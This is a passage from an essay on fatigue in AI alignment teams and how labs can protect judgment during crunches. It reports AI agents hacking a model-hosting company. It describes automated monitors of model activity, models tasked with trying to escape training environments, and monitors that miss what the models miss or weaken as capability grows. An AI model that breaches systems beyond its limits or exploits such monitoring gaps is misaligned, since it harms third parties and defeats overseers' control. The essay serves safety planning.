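Long hours are easiest to defend when people know what to do and someone else will catch their mistakes. The engineers who built Codex in seven weeks were in roughly this position. Salamon finds it more plausible that long hours help people who have a better plan than most for reducing AI risk, though she has doubts even about them. She also welcomes people pushing their limits on work that excites them. A developer could reasonably let someone spend a long evening building a new test, but it should be stricter about the hours of whoever decides whether the model has passed.

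### When a short burst is worth its cost

Suppose a team member sleeps five hours a night instead of eight for five nights and spends the extra time working. She gains 15 hours of work, but loses 16 if she then needs two eight-hour working days off to recover. Over the fortnight, she has only moved work from the second week to the first. Two days may not be enough, since laboratory volunteers were still impaired after three full nights of recovery.

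A burst is therefore worthwhile only if work is worth more this week than next, which is sometimes true. When AI agents from OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, people had to stop the attack before anything else. OpenAI says it immediately paused research use of its most advanced models in runs that could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. In the first day or two of such an incident, an hour of work is worth far more than an hour the following week.

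In the next stage, OpenAI restored a limited way of running code fairly quickly, then reviewed its research tasks one at a time to decide which could safely resume. Many were still paused in mid-August. Each decision needed careful judgment, and few would have been much worse for waiting until morning. A team that kept working as it did on the first night would be using an emergency schedule for work that takes weeks.

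A sensible rule would be to give each burst an end date and schedule the recovery before the burst starts. The team should also avoid ending a burst with its most important decision. This is hard because the extra work is often meant to prepare evidence for that decision. If the decision can wait two days, the people who prepared the evidence can sleep before they defend it. If it can't, someone who did not take part in the burst should make it.

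### Checkers that do not tire

One could reply that AI systems don't need sleep, so if they can watch the training runs and check the research, it may matter much less whether 12 people are tired.

The reply is largely right about monitoring. In the system OpenAI described in August, simple detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every step as it generates text. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and recorded reasoning. The company estimated that the system used about 20 percent as much computing power as the models it monitors. Watching for a rare signal through the night is the kind of work sleepy people do worst, so handing it to software relieves the team of the task for which the evidence that fatigue harms performance is strongest.

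AI systems can also attack the developer's defenses without getting bored, and they can test many more routes than a small human team could. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes teams of the company's strongest models continuously trying to escape from the closed environments where it trains new ones.

But the monitors may miss the same things as the models they watch, particularly if one company built both in similar ways. OpenAI points out that a model is easier to catch if it writes down its plan to cheat. According to InfoCom, OpenAI has also found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable. The automated check could therefore weaken during the months when the team relied on it most.

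If the monitors raise no alarms for three weeks, the models may be behaving well or the monitors may have stopped working, and somebody has to notice if it's the latter. Software can test the monitors by planting a known fault and checking whether they find it, and the US agencies' guidance recommends that both humans and AI systems attack the monitors. But a person still needs imagination to choose faults that resemble the ones she fears, and doubt to judge how much a passed test proves.

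People also still decide how much risk is acceptable, even if an AI system writes the report. If the system condenses 200 pages of evidence into two, a tired manager may not ask what it left out. Even a good summary may not help if the manager sticks with a failing plan, as the sleepless players of the business game did.

AI assistance may also increase the human workload. More research means more claims to check, and more monitoring can mean more alerts. One hundred alerts a week, at half an hour each, would take 50 hours, which is more than one person's working week. The developer should measure whether the tools reduce the number of decisions that reach the team. If they only make each decision quicker to prepare, people may face more decisions in the same day.

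### What the team could change

More trained people would help with almost everything, but the developer has to hire them before the crunch period or in its first weeks. Suppose that a new member takes eight weeks to become useful and needs ten hours a week of a colleague's time until then. If he starts in the first week, he provides 18 useful weeks, or 756 hours, for 80 hours of training. If he starts with ten weeks left, he provides only 84 hours for the same training, so the team gains almost nothing. Early hiring matters even more if the developer also wants shorter shifts, since residents in the ROSTERS trial made more serious errors when shorter shifts left each of them with more patients.

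Protecting sleep takes effect at once. If each of the 12 slept seven and a half hours instead of six, the team would lose 126 waking hours a week, as much working time as three people provide at 42 hours each. But if the change shortened everyone's week from 66.5 hours to 56, the munitions curve implies that the whole team would lose only about 15 hours' worth of output. People would probably also make better use of the remaining hours, though nobody has measured how much better. A manager who looks only at the 126 lost hours will be tempted to cut sleep.

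Tired people judge their own state poorly, so the team needs a rule to protect against fatigue, such as a limit on duty hours. The team could also bar anyone from approving a training run on the day after a night alert. Such a rule will do little good if the only people who can do the job are the ones it sends home. The limit should be binding enough to keep a training run paused until a rested person is available, unlike the US Navy's guidelines on rest, which could not keep a ship in port.

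A rested second decision-maker takes much less staff time than round-the-clock cover. A team that makes one major approval every two weeks will make 13 in six months. Giving a reviewer a full eight-hour day for each one takes 104 hours, less than 1 percent of the team's time. The reviewer should have stayed out of the night alerts and the rush to prepare the evidence, because people who are tired together tend to miss the same things. The reviewer must also be able to stop the run. On flight 808, two men could see that the approach was going wrong, but the captain continued.

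IT之家 reports that OpenAI wants several senior managers to review each safety case, any of whom could veto the run. This is safer than relying on one reviewer, provided that they aren't all tired from the same long week and reading the same summary. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz would also give vetoes to the board and to technical staff, so that one level of management didn't hold them all. He wasn't writing about fatigue, but his proposal would help with it because people at different levels are less likely to have lost sleep to the same meetings. More vetoes also mean that more people must read the evidence properly, and a small team has to answer all their questions.

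Doing fewer things is probably the best place to start. The artillery teams also dropped work, but they did it under pressure and dropped some of the preparation they needed most. An alignment team could decide in the first week which tests it would run on every model, which research it would leave unchecked and unused, and how many training runs it could oversee at once. OpenAI made a similar choice when it moved safety and alignment work to its new secure systems first and left many other tasks paused. For the invented team, covering one post instead of three would free 336 hours a week, equivalent to eight people working 42 hours each and more than any plausible increase in working hours would gain.

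The team risks dropping a task that matters, such as a test that seems unimportant in week 2 but might have revealed a problem in week 14. A written list of what nobody is checking would at least show the gaps to the people who approve a run, and it would make it harder for the company to treat silence from the team as a clean result.

A slower pace would ease all of these problems, but an alignment team can't usually impose one. According to InfoCom, OpenAI says that pausing training of its most capable models put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it had to decide without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. It now wants common standards so that more careful companies don't fall behind. OpenAI also acknowledges that its new safety requirements slow its releases. So a company can choose to slow down in a crunch, but competition may make it reluctant to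 do so for long.

A pause in training does not necessarily give safety staff a rest. In August 2026, OpenAI's engineers had to rebuild research systems, extend monitoring and move paused work to more secure environments. The company called this substantial engineering work, and some of the busiest people may well have been those whose judgment it needed when training resumed. A developer that wants a pause to reduce fatigue has to schedule recovery time for the alignment team in addition to the time needed for repairs.
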